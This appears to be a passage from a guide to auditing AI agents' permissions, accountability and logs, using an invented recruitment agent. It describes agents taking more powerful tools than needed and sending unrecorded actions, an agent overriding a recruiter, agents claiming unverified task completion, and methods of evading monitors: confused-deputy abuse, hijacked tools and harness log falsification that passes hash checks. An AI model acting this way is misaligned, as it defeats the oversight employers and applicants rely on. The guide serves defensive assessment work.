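Only the third row has no apparent problem, and even there the assessor has two matching statements but no proof that they are true. The assessor can test the table with three questions.

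**Who can stop the system?** The assessor asks the named person to stop a test copy. In this case the head of recruitment may turn out to have the authority but no login, while the engineer has a login but would want permission first. At night, that could leave nobody able to act. (Whether the recruiters can intervene in individual decisions is a separate check.)

To check who approves changes, the assessor picks several recent ones from the version history and asks for the record of each approval. Changes to prompts and permissions need the same check as changes to code, because a company may require two engineers to review a single line of code but let anyone on the team rewrite the instructions an agent uses to rank applicants.

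**Who answers for an error?** The assessor can follow one real complaint from start to finish to find out who investigated it, who had the power to reverse the decision and who replied to the applicant. If the recruiters and the supplier passed the complaint back and forth, the table has a gap even if every cell has a name in it.

The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI extends an existing technical standard for government AI. Under criterion AGT.1.1, government agencies must identify what each agent is responsible for doing and make people accountable for the resulting decisions, even if the agent decided by itself over several steps. The addendum lists methods that this "may include", such as defining accountability for data from outside systems and keeping records that others can audit. Because these methods are optional, an assessor can fail an agency that has made nobody accountable,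 but not one that established accountability another way. The addendum does not bind private companies, but they can use the criterion as a check.

### Provider, deployer and Article 25

For a high-risk system under the AI Act, the table must also show which company is the provider and which is the deployer. The provider is responsible for the system itself, including its design, documentation and conformity assessment, while the deployer is responsible for how it uses the system. Deployers must, for example, tell people when AI is used in decisions about them and assign competent people to oversee it, according to the legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026).

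Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22*, a law firm's guide for employers, adds that rejected applicants may have a right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. But the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* The assessor should therefore check both that someone is assigned to write explanations and that the supplier contract gives the employer access to the evidence needed.

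A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this happens if the deployer:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

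The same rules apply to distributors, importers and other third parties. Only the first rule mentions contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so a clause stating that "the customer is always the deployer" does not settle whether the other two apply. For a recruitment agent, it is more useful to ask who gave the system the task of evaluating applicants. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way to become a provider, so the hypothetical company is probably both provider and deployer if it set up the agent itself.

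When the provider role passes to someone else, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but still has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a statement can have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

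Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. An assessor should ask for this agreement early, because a supplier whose terms forbid high-risk uses may refuse to sign one, and the provider might then have to switch models.

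### Separating the owner of a risk from its monitor

A responsibility table can be complete and still give one person too many roles. If the head of recruitment introduced the agent, reports on the time it saves and decides whether its error rate is acceptable, nobody is well placed to object.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a useful way to divide these roles. Under Measure 8.1, signatories with the most advanced models commit to allocating four responsibilities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes who should hold each.

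| Responsibility | Holder under the code | Possible holder in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervises how the company manages the risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | A board member |
| Ownership: manages the risk and responds to incidents | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of product | Head of recruitment |
| Support and monitoring: helps to assess the risk and watches how the owner manages it | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Compliance manager |
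| Assurance: tells the board whether all this is adequate | Head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal auditor or outside firm |

The code makes the person who runs a risky activity responsible for its risk, so a head of product cannot leave safety to another department. But it assigns monitoring to someone with no responsibility for that activity. The requirements are lighter for small companies, where a single board member may take on oversight.

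The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, analyses how to interpret these commitments. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The study interprets the measure based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist.

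The code covers models, not the systems that companies build with them, so an assessor should not record a breach when a recruitment company combines two of the four roles. The separation of roles is still a good source of interview questions. The most revealing question is usually whether the person who monitors the agent has ever disagreed with the person who runs it.

### Four lists of permissions

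Once the assessor knows who may grant permissions, they find out which permissions the agent has. There are four possible answers, each from a different source.

| List | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | What the agent is meant to be able to do | Instructions for use, technical documentation, list of capabilities |
| Granted | What the access settings allow, including rights inherited from groups | Live settings of every connected system |
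| Reachable | What somebody with the agent's credentials and connections can actually do | Attempts in a test copy |
| Used | What the agent has done | Operating records over a representative period |

The granted and reachable lists differ surprisingly often. A setting called "run database queries" looks like one modest permission, but it may let the agent read, change and delete every record. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish capability (the technical means to act) from authority (the right to act). People can usually tell the two apart and stay out of a room that was left unlocked by mistake. Bucci and Lu warn that an automated system without effective controls acts up to the limit of its capability.

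Each difference between the lists points to a different problem.

| Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Granted but not declared | The documentation is out of date, or nobody intended the access |
| Declared but not granted | The documentation describes a function that the agent cannot perform |
| Reachable but not granted | A control has failed, or the agent has a way round it |
| Granted but never used | The agent may not need the permission, unless it is for rare events |
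| Used but not declared | The agent works outside its documented purpose |
| Used but not reachable | Somebody has changed the access since, or another user acted under the agent's name |

Before drawing any conclusion, the assessor has to check that the documentation and the settings list permissions at the same level of detail. If the documentation has one entry for "calendar" but the settings have separate entries for reading, creating and cancelling appointments, the totals will differ even though nothing is undeclared. The assessor also has to compare the entries by name, because the difference between the totals can understate the number of undeclared permissions. If the documentation lists nine permissions and the settings list fourteen, the difference is five, but if one of the nine is missing from the settings, six of the fourteen are undeclared.

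#### The five unexplained permissions

In the invented example, the agent has 14 permissions, including all 9 that were declared, so 5 remain unexplained. For each of these 5, the assessor asks who requested it, who approved it, which task needs it and when the agent last used it. Three months of records cover about 3,600 applications. If the agent never used a permission in that time, its ordinary work probably doesn't depend on it.

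One of the five permissions lets the agent delete candidate records, which none of its work requires. The permission also undermines the recruiters' approval of rejections. If the agent deletes an applicant's record, the applicant drops out of the process before any recruiter can decide on a rejection, and the company loses evidence it would need to explain what happened.

Data protection law may require the company to delete old applications, but that doesn't mean the agent needs permission to delete them. A simple scheduled program could do it without access to current applications. If the agent has to do it, the company should declare the permission and restrict it to records past their deletion date.

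The quickest fix would be to add five lines to the documentation. The declared and granted lists would then match, so the agent would meet a requirement to declare its permissions, but it would still not meet a requirement to hold only those it needs. The assessor should check each requirement separately and ask for a reason for every added line.

### Least privilege

In computer security, the second requirement is called the principle of least privilege. A person or program should have only the access it needs for the job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of per-task access limits back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reset an employee's access for every new task.

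Most organisations don't manage even that. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs exercised only 1% of their permissions, and another study, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents add to the problem by choosing more powerful tools than they need. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. The 1% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because an emergency permission can be necessary yet go unused for years. Even so, a surplus like the recruitment agent's is probably normal.

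*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a real audit of an agent that checked the identity of a financial firm's customers. The agent's tools ran with the broad permissions of a shared service account because the firm's access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. The auditors found that the agent could do more than any individual case required and that the access review did not justify the extra permissions. They did not find that anyone had abused a tool.

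The paper argues that the deployer of such an agent breaches its obligations before any attack takes place, because the agent has tools that go beyond its instructions for use. This is plausible but not certain. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to keep their use of a high-risk system within its instructions, and restricting permissions is an obvious measure. But the article does not mention permissions, and a deployer could argue that it has never used the surplus ones. The finding is easier to defend if the assessor records it against a requirement that deals with permissions directly, such as the Agentic Trust Framework's lists of permitted resources and actions.

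Agents may make the 1975 ideal easier to achieve, because an agent's task usually arrives as text and software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that this is feasible, and points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable the model is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious, because the text of a task can be ambiguous and an attacker who manipulates it may obtain broader permissions than anyone intended. The software that calculates permissions therefore also belongs in the scope of an assessment.

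### Delegation and sub-agents

Some agents divide their work among sub-agents. The recruitment agent, for instance, might start a scheduling agent for each vacancy. Bucci and Lu describe delegation as a chain in which every party acts on authority from someone else, normally with narrower limits at each step. No automated system creates its own authority, so the chain has to lead back to a person or organisation that originally held the authority.

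If *P* stands for a set of permissions, the basic rule is:

*P*<sub>sub-agent</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>parent</sub>

The sub-agent can have only permissions that its parent also has. This rule must continue to hold over time, so when the parent loses a permission, the sub-agent must lose it too.

Limiting a sub-agent to its parent's permissions can still give it more than it needs. A scheduling sub-agent may need only two permissions, to read calendars and create appointments, but a hypothetical recruitment agent with 14 permissions could pass on all of them, including the power to delete records. An assessor therefore compares the sub-agent's permissions with its task as well as with its parent's permissions.

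The rule also fails to prevent what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. For example, a recruiter who has no right to delete records could have the agent delete them if the agent checks only its own permissions. To prevent this, the system has to allow an action only if both the requester and the agent have the right to perform it.

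The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the guidance's hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The guidance recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and giving any delegation an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

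Separate agents can also be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine across departments. If one agent can read applicants' files, another can send email outside the company, and the two exchange messages, together they can send an applicant's file to a stranger. An assessment of either agent alone would not find this. This is a particular risk if the company follows the otherwise sensible advice to move interview booking to a separate agent.

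### Negative tests

Settings show what should happen when an agent attempts a forbidden action. In a negative test, the assessor attempts the action and checks whether the system blocks it. The assessor needs to do this on a copy of the system with invented applicants, because on the live system the attempt could delete real records if the control failed.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the copy's access settings with those of the live system. If they differ, the result applies only to the copy.
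2. Perform a permitted action with the agent's credentials. If this fails too, the connection may be broken, and a refusal in the next step would prove nothing.
3. Attempt the forbidden action directly with the same credentials, without involving the model.
4. Check the target. An error message is not enough, because the system may have deleted the record before the error occurred.
5. Find the refusal in the log, with the time, the identity used, the action attempted and the rule that blocked it.

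A refusal that leaves no log entry is only a partial pass, because repeated attempts are often the first sign that somebody has taken control of an agent. It also helps to run the test through the agent itself, with a request that mixes legitimate and forbidden work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. It is welcome if the model declines such a request, but this is weak evidence about the permissions, since the model might agree next time.

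To choose the tests, an assessor can use the five levels at which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* defines least privilege.

| Level | What the system should limit | Test on the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Call a tool that is missing from its list, using the tool's name |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Book an interview during the ranking step |
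| Argument | Which object, recipient or amount the action affects | Open the calendar of a manager who has no vacancy |
| Data | How much information comes back | Request a candidate's record and look for fields that ranking does not need |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Request an application file as the scheduling agent |

Many companies control only the first level. The recruitment agent may have a good reason to use the calendar tool, but it may also have access to the chief executive's appointments. The Directorate's guidance gives almost the same example of an overly broad permission, a calendar bot that can see all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's.

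### Fail-closed tests

The software that checks permissions can fail. A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the check produces an error, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. Bucci and Lu argue that a system should refuse any action it cannot confirm is authorised, including during network outages.

To test this, the assessor causes the errors deliberately in the safe copy and then requests an action that the agent is normally allowed to perform. A forbidden action would be a poor choice, since the system might refuse it for the usual reason. Useful faults include:

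- switching off the service that checks permissions
- delaying its answer until the request times out
- damaging the file that contains the rules
- withdrawing a permission while the agent is in the middle of a task

In each case the system should refuse the action and log the error. The last fault often reveals a problem that the others miss. Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts, so the agent can keep using a permission that somebody withdrew an hour ago. The assessor should measure how soon a withdrawal takes effect. Even a good system can have some delay, because an action may already be under way when the permission is withdrawn. Bucci and Lu suggest deciding in advance whether such actions may finish.

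If the permission service is down for a morning, the invented agent refuses to book interviews, and applicants may miss out on appointments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. False refusals matter because staff who get too many tend to ask for broader permissions. Failing closed is still the right choice for recruitment, since a recruiter can book an interview by telephone but may be unable to recover a deleted record.

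### Shared credentials, inherited rights and absent owners

Surplus permissions usually have ordinary causes, and three of them account for much of what an assessor is likely to find.

When several agents, or an agent and a few employees, sign in with the same key, the log shows what happened but not who did it, and nobody can block one agent without blocking everyone else who uses that key. The assessor can start by asking for a list of keys, and can also disable the recruitment agent's key in the test copy to see what else stops working.

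An agent can inherit administrator rights when an engineer sets it up under an administrator's account to get it running, or adds it to a group whose rights somebody later extends. The agent's own settings may show only limited rights because the extra ones come from the group. The assessor has to trace every group the agent belongs to, and every group that contains those groups.

An agent's named owner may have left or changed jobs, leaving nobody to review its permissions. Requests for approval may then go to a mailbox that nobody reads. To find such cases, the assessor compares the list of owners with the current staff list. The assessor then contacts the owners, because someone can still work for the company without knowing that they own an agent.

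The Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and keeping a register of approved agents that the organisation regularly compares with the agents that are running. The comparison should look for running agents that are missing from the register, and so have no approval, and for registered agents that are no longer running, which may have left working credentials behind. The Australian Government lists this kind of lingering access as a risk when agencies retire agents carelessly.

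### What a passing test suite leaves open

Some of these tests can run automatically. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against a policy. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes a suite of nine test files for the toolkit, with three levels (Baseline, Standard and Advanced). Several of the suite's requirements correspond closely to the checks above. The suite is separate from Microsoft's statement on the Agentic Trust Framework.

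| Requirement | Level | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 | Baseline | The software intercepts every tool call before it runs, with no way round |
| B-5 | Baseline | An error in the policy check leads to refusal and a log entry |
| B-6 | Baseline | A lower-level policy cannot relax a ban set at a higher level |
| S-3 | Standard | A sub-agent's trust ceiling is no higher than its parent's |
| S-4 | Standard | The policy applies to every tool that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools |

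This is a good technical example because each test cites the clause it checks, so a failure shows which requirement was not met. Developers can also rerun the suite after every change. B-6 is especially useful in a large company, where a central ban on deleting records must apply regardless of what an individual team writes in its own policy.

But the tests run on the toolkit's software packages, not on a company's installation. They can show that the toolkit refuses an action when its policy check fails, but not that a company has connected all its tools through the toolkit. If a developer gave the recruitment agent a direct connection to the applicant database, the agent can use that connection without any check, and the tests will still pass. An assessor has to look for such connections in the company's network and credentials.

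The evidence Microsoft asks for does not close this gap. To register as conformant, an organisation runs the suite itself and links to the results. It also needs at least one deployment, but an evaluation counts. AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, a comparable specification for controlling agents' actions, by contrast requires the system to do real work in production. Microsoft's own list of conformant software places the .NET version at the Standard level, which covers six specifications, but names tests for only two of them. It names none for the audit specification, which even the Baseline level requires.

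Microsoft also maps the levels to laws and calls the mapping "indicative". For human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, it points to two decisions the software can make to hold back an action, provided the company using the software connects them to a human approval process. Passing the suite does not show that this process exists or that anyone in it reads the requests.

The specifications also leave the content of the policy to the company. None of the toolkit's listed requirements obliges a company to grant only the permissions an agent needs. AARM only recommends least privilege, though it makes intercepting every action mandatory. Both specifications mainly cover whether the software applies a policy, and a company can write a policy that allows far too much. If the invented company's policy allowed all 14 permissions, the toolkit could pass every test and still let the agent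 delete candidate records.

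## Checking traceability and auditability

Permission tests show what an agent can do. The assessor also needs a log of the hypothetical recruitment agent's actions to find out whether it has ever deleted a candidate's record.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the inputs, versions, permissions and people behind it. Auditability is the ability of someone outside the team to obtain the records, trust them and use them to check a claim. A system can be traceable without being auditable. Suppose an applicant asks the company why they were rejected. An engineer finds the ranking in the supplier's dashboard and the prompt in a chat thread, and remembers that the model changed that week. The engineer's explanation may be correct, but an outside assessor could not confirm it, because the assessor has no login for the dashboard, anyone on the team can edit the chat thread,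 and only the engineer's memory dates the model change.

Some definitions of auditability do not require the evidence to be trustworthy. CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, defines auditability as the capability of collecting evidence about a system and making it available for an audit. A company could meet that definition by handing over a log that its own administrators had rewritten.

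### What makes an outside audit possible

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, name the availability, accessibility and traceability of data, decisions and processes as the basis of auditability. An auditor needs documentation, data with a known origin, access to logs and information about the model. The system doesn't have to be able to explain itself, although that helps. They group the barriers into four kinds:

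| Barrier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical | Opaque models; systems that keep learning after release |
| Organisational | Incomplete documentation and logging, often because busy developers see them as optional |
| Tools and methods | No common metrics; tools that measure systems but do little to hold anyone accountable |
| Regulatory | Abstract rules; little protection for independent auditors against lawsuits |

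The organisational barriers matter most for an agent like the one in the example, because the company can remove them itself.

Verma and colleagues describe two cases that show how much access matters. The US justice system uses a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and its developer keeps the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what happened later and found that the program overpredicted the risk for Black defendants. The developer disputed the charge of bias. Outsiders could measure the overall pattern of errors, but a defendant could not trace an individual score. The Dutch student finance agency, by contrast, gave outside auditors the data and documentation for its fraud-risk algorithm. The auditors found indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and the government apologised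 and announced €61 million in compensation. But the agency had used the algorithm since 2012, and its auditability did not help those students until the audit took place.

### What a record of an action should hold

A usable record lets a stranger work out what happened without asking the team. For one rejection letter from the hypothetical agent, it could look like this:

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
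|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 November 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Nobody can tell whether approval came first |
| Identity | The recruitment agent's own account | An employee or another agent may have acted |
| Instruction | "Process vacancy 31", from a named recruiter | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its task |
| Model and configuration | Versions of the model, prompts and tools | A later test may examine a different system |
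| Data used | Versions of the application and job description | The agent may have read the wrong file |
| Tool call | "Send email", with recipient, text and attachments | The log shows an email but not who received it |
| Permission relied on | Right to send letters, with the date and grantor | Use of an undeclared permission goes unnoticed |
| Human approval | A named recruiter approved this letter at 10:01:50 | Approved and unapproved letters look the same |
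| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 10:02:15 | A failed attempt looks like a sent letter |

These details are usually stored in several systems, so each entry also needs a shared reference number that links the agent's log to the approval system and the mail server.

Logs often record that an action took place but omit its details. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call such an action "covered" but not "recoverable", and give the example of a log that notes a database call without the query or the data returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action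 but not details such as the recipient.

The approval field needs particular care because an agent's own software may write it. In an example by Zhao, a user clicks "confirm" for an email in an agent's chat window and the agent logs the click, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that email. The click shows only that somebody used the account. If a recruiter changes a proposal, the record should also show what changed and why. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format in which every override includes the exact edit and the person's reason.

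### What Article 12 requires and leaves open

Article 12 of the AI Act is short. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification
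- the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

This requirement concerns what the system can do, so an agent could meet it even if the employer had switched logging off. The assessor therefore has to check separately that logs exist. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, notes that Article 26(6) also requires deployers to retain logs for at least six months.

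Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP wrongly presents this list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. A recruitment agent's log can omit a reference database without breaching Article 12.

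For other systems, the article does not specify which fields to log, who should write the log or how to protect it from changes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for conformance, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. This goes further than the law's wording, but Article 12 does require logs that help the deployer monitor the system, and an employer can hardly monitor 900 proposed rejections a month with a log that leaves out approvals.

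Two standards are meant to fill in the details. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 will connect it to the Act. In September 2026, Zhao found that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 already requires the documentation to explain and justify how the provider decided which events to log, and assessors can use the same requirement. An assessor would find a weakness before opening the log if the hypothetical company could not explain why its agent logs interview bookings but not deletions.

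### Hash chains and outside witnesses

A log is weak evidence if somebody can change it without leaving a trace. Many systems address this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

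Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before applying the hash function *H*. Suppose the recruitment agent's log has three entries, with shortened, invented fingerprints:

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, agent proposes rejecting applicant 417 | Starting value and entry 1 | 7c1 |
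| 2 | 10:01, recruiter decides to keep applicant 417 | 7c1 and entry 2 | e40 |
| 3 | 10:02, agent sends a rejection letter | e40 and entry 3 | 2b9 |

The log shows that the agent ignored the recruiter. If someone changes "keep" to "reject" in entry 2 to hide this, the change is exposed when the assessor recalculates the fingerprints, because entry 2 no longer produces e40. If the forger also replaces e40 with the new fingerprint, entry 3 no longer produces 2b9.

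However, the calculation requires no secret, so a forger who can edit the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards and give the assessor a consistent chain that ends in, say, d15. Signing the entries does not help if the forger also controls the signing key.

An outside witness solves this problem. At 10:03 the company sends the last fingerprint, 2b9, to a party it does not control, such as a timestamping service or the assessment firm. A forged chain that ends in d15 will not match the fingerprint the witness holds. The witness never sees the log, so the applicant's details stay private.

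| Alteration | Hash chain alone | Chain with 2b9 held by a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete entry 2 but leave the other fingerprints | Exposed | Exposed |
| Delete entry 3 | Not exposed; the first two entries still match | Exposed |
| Change entry 2 and recalculate everything after it | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Do the same before the witness receives a fingerprint | Not exposed | Not exposed |
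| Write a false entry in the first place | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Never write the entry | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The assessor should therefore ask how often the company sends fingerprints out. If it sends them daily, staff have up to a day to rewrite an entry. The assessor should also ask who holds the fingerprints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log.

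### Why an intact log can be incomplete

The last two rows of the table describe the most serious weakness, which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the program that calls tools for an AI model and usually writes the log as well. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log while it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

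Logs can also have gaps without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, and panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI model flagged 49% and 5%.

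The successful method used a second log, written outside the harness, that recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs started, and the files changed on the computer. Software then checked the harness's log against this one for missing events, which were omissions, and extra entries, which were inventions or rewrites. The method caught all 28 falsified logs. In a harder test, with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

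These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to recruitment. The outside log can also be wrong. When a harness gave the model a false test result, the record of their conversation repeated it, and only the test program's own log revealed the error. But the principle should hold for other agents, because a mail server records a letter regardless of what the agent's software writes in its own log.

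Sequence numbers can also reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, places independent recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and delegation, and numbers the entries on each channel. If entry 57 is missing, the gap between 56 and 58 is visible. But an action on an unmonitored channel leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

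### Capturing evidence at the time of action

Companies cannot add most of this evidence later. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) presents a system that builds a record of coding agents' work from their session transcripts. The system matches each request with its outcome and removes sensitive content before writing the event to a hash-chained log. If an agent says a task is finished, the system treats that as a claim that needs separate evidence, such as a test run after the last edit.

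One test of a prototype covered 45 real sessions from one developer. Of 3,548 requested file edits, 40 never succeeded, so a log written when each edit was requested would have included changes that were never made. Of 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 had no recorded check between the edit and the claim. The developer may have checked some of them by hand, which the prototype could not detect. Because these figures come from one person's work, they are weak evidence of how often agents in general make unsupported claims.

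The design has a limit that follows from the *Hearsay* experiments. The prototype read transcripts that the agent's own software had written, so the new log would lack anything the software left out. An employer that copied this approach would still need a separate source, such as the mail server.

### The reconstruction test

The most direct check of traceability is to choose past outcomes at random and try to reconstruct each one from the records alone. The assessor first decides which period to cover and which fields are essential, then draws the sample from the applicant database rather than the agent's log, because a sample from the log would exclude any decision missing from it.

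For each outcome, the assessor tries to establish what the agent read, which versions it used, what it proposed, who approved the proposal and what happened next. The team is allowed to export records but not to explain them. To test auditability as well, the assessor watches the export or obtains the records directly from the systems that hold them.

To rebuild a decision, the assessor only has to be able to trace the outcome back to its causes. This doesn't require running the model again. The same model can give a different answer to the same application, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

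Suppose the assessor draws 59 of the invented agent's decisions, the number that would rule out a failure rate of 5% if all were clean, and cannot rebuild 2 of them. The observed rate is 2/59, or 3.4%. The true rate *p* could be higher. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the value at which a sample of 59 would contain two or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>59</sup> + 59*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>58</sup> + 1,711*p*²(1 − *p*)<sup>57</sup> = 0.05

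The terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures, and 1,711 is the number of ways to pick two decisions out of 59. The solution is about 0.103, so the upper bound is about 10%. If the sample is representative of the 900 rejections proposed each month, the best estimate is that about 31 of them cannot be rebuilt, but the number could plausibly be as high as 93.

The causes matter as much as the rate. If both decisions were made on an afternoon when the logging service was down, the company may have a single fault that it can fix. But if the records lack the prompt version because engineers sometimes edit prompts without saving the old text, the problem will recur.

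A missing record does not prove that anyone broke a rule. If the approval field is empty because the company lost a log file, the recruiter may still have approved the rejection. Zhao recommends calling such a case undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and reporting the lost log as a separate finding.

### The reverse test

The reconstruction test can miss actions that leave no outcome in the applicant database. If the hypothetical agent deleted a candidate's record, the assessor could not select that case from the database. In the reverse test, the assessor therefore starts with an action known from another source and checks whether it was recorded.

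| Known action | Where the assessor finds it | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A rejection letter went out | Mail server | Proposal, approval and tool call |
| The agent booked an interview | Calendar system | Tool call and permission relied on |
| An applicant submitted a form | Website's receipt log | The application, or an entry for its deletion |
| The assessor submitted an invented application | The assessor's own notes | The complete history |

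The invented application is especially useful because the assessor knows exactly what should be in the log. The company has to agree to the test, but the people who run the agent should not know when it will take place.

Zhao gives an example of such a comparison. An agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and records three external emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its usual route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The assessor needs another record to determine which happened, and this is one more reason to give each agent its own credentials.

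The comparison should also run the other way, from the log to the mail server, to find letters that the agent recorded but never sent.

One reliable counterexample disproves the claim that a recruiter approved every letter, but supporting the claim requires evidence that every letter was recorded. Zhao proves this with two possible histories that leave identical logs. In one, every action had approval, and in the other the agent also took an unapproved action and did not record it, so no method of reading the log can tell the histories apart. The practical solution is to send every letter through a mail server that the agent's team does not control and compare all of the server's records, not just a sample, with the approvals.

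### How much to record

Privacy is the strongest objection to fuller logging. The recruitment agent handles 1,200 applications a month, and a log that copied each one would create a second store of CVs for people to misuse or steal. Secrets also end up in logs by accident. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions, but none in their filtered log. Some of the strings were there because agents had repeated them in their own messages.

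A company can avoid copying applications into the log by keeping them in the applicant database and logging only a fingerprint of each. An assessor can then confirm that the stored application is the one the agent read. The company should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint, because an outsider could otherwise test guesses at short items, such as a date of birth, against it.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with traceability. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, erases the sensitive content of old entries but keeps their hashes and decisions, so the hash chain can still be verified. The company can then prove that it rejected an application on a certain day, but it can no longer show what the agent read. The six-month retention period required of deployers may also be shorter than the time in which an applicant can bring a claim. The company should set its retention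 period with legal advice and state it in the documentation, and the assessor should draw the reconstruction sample from that period.

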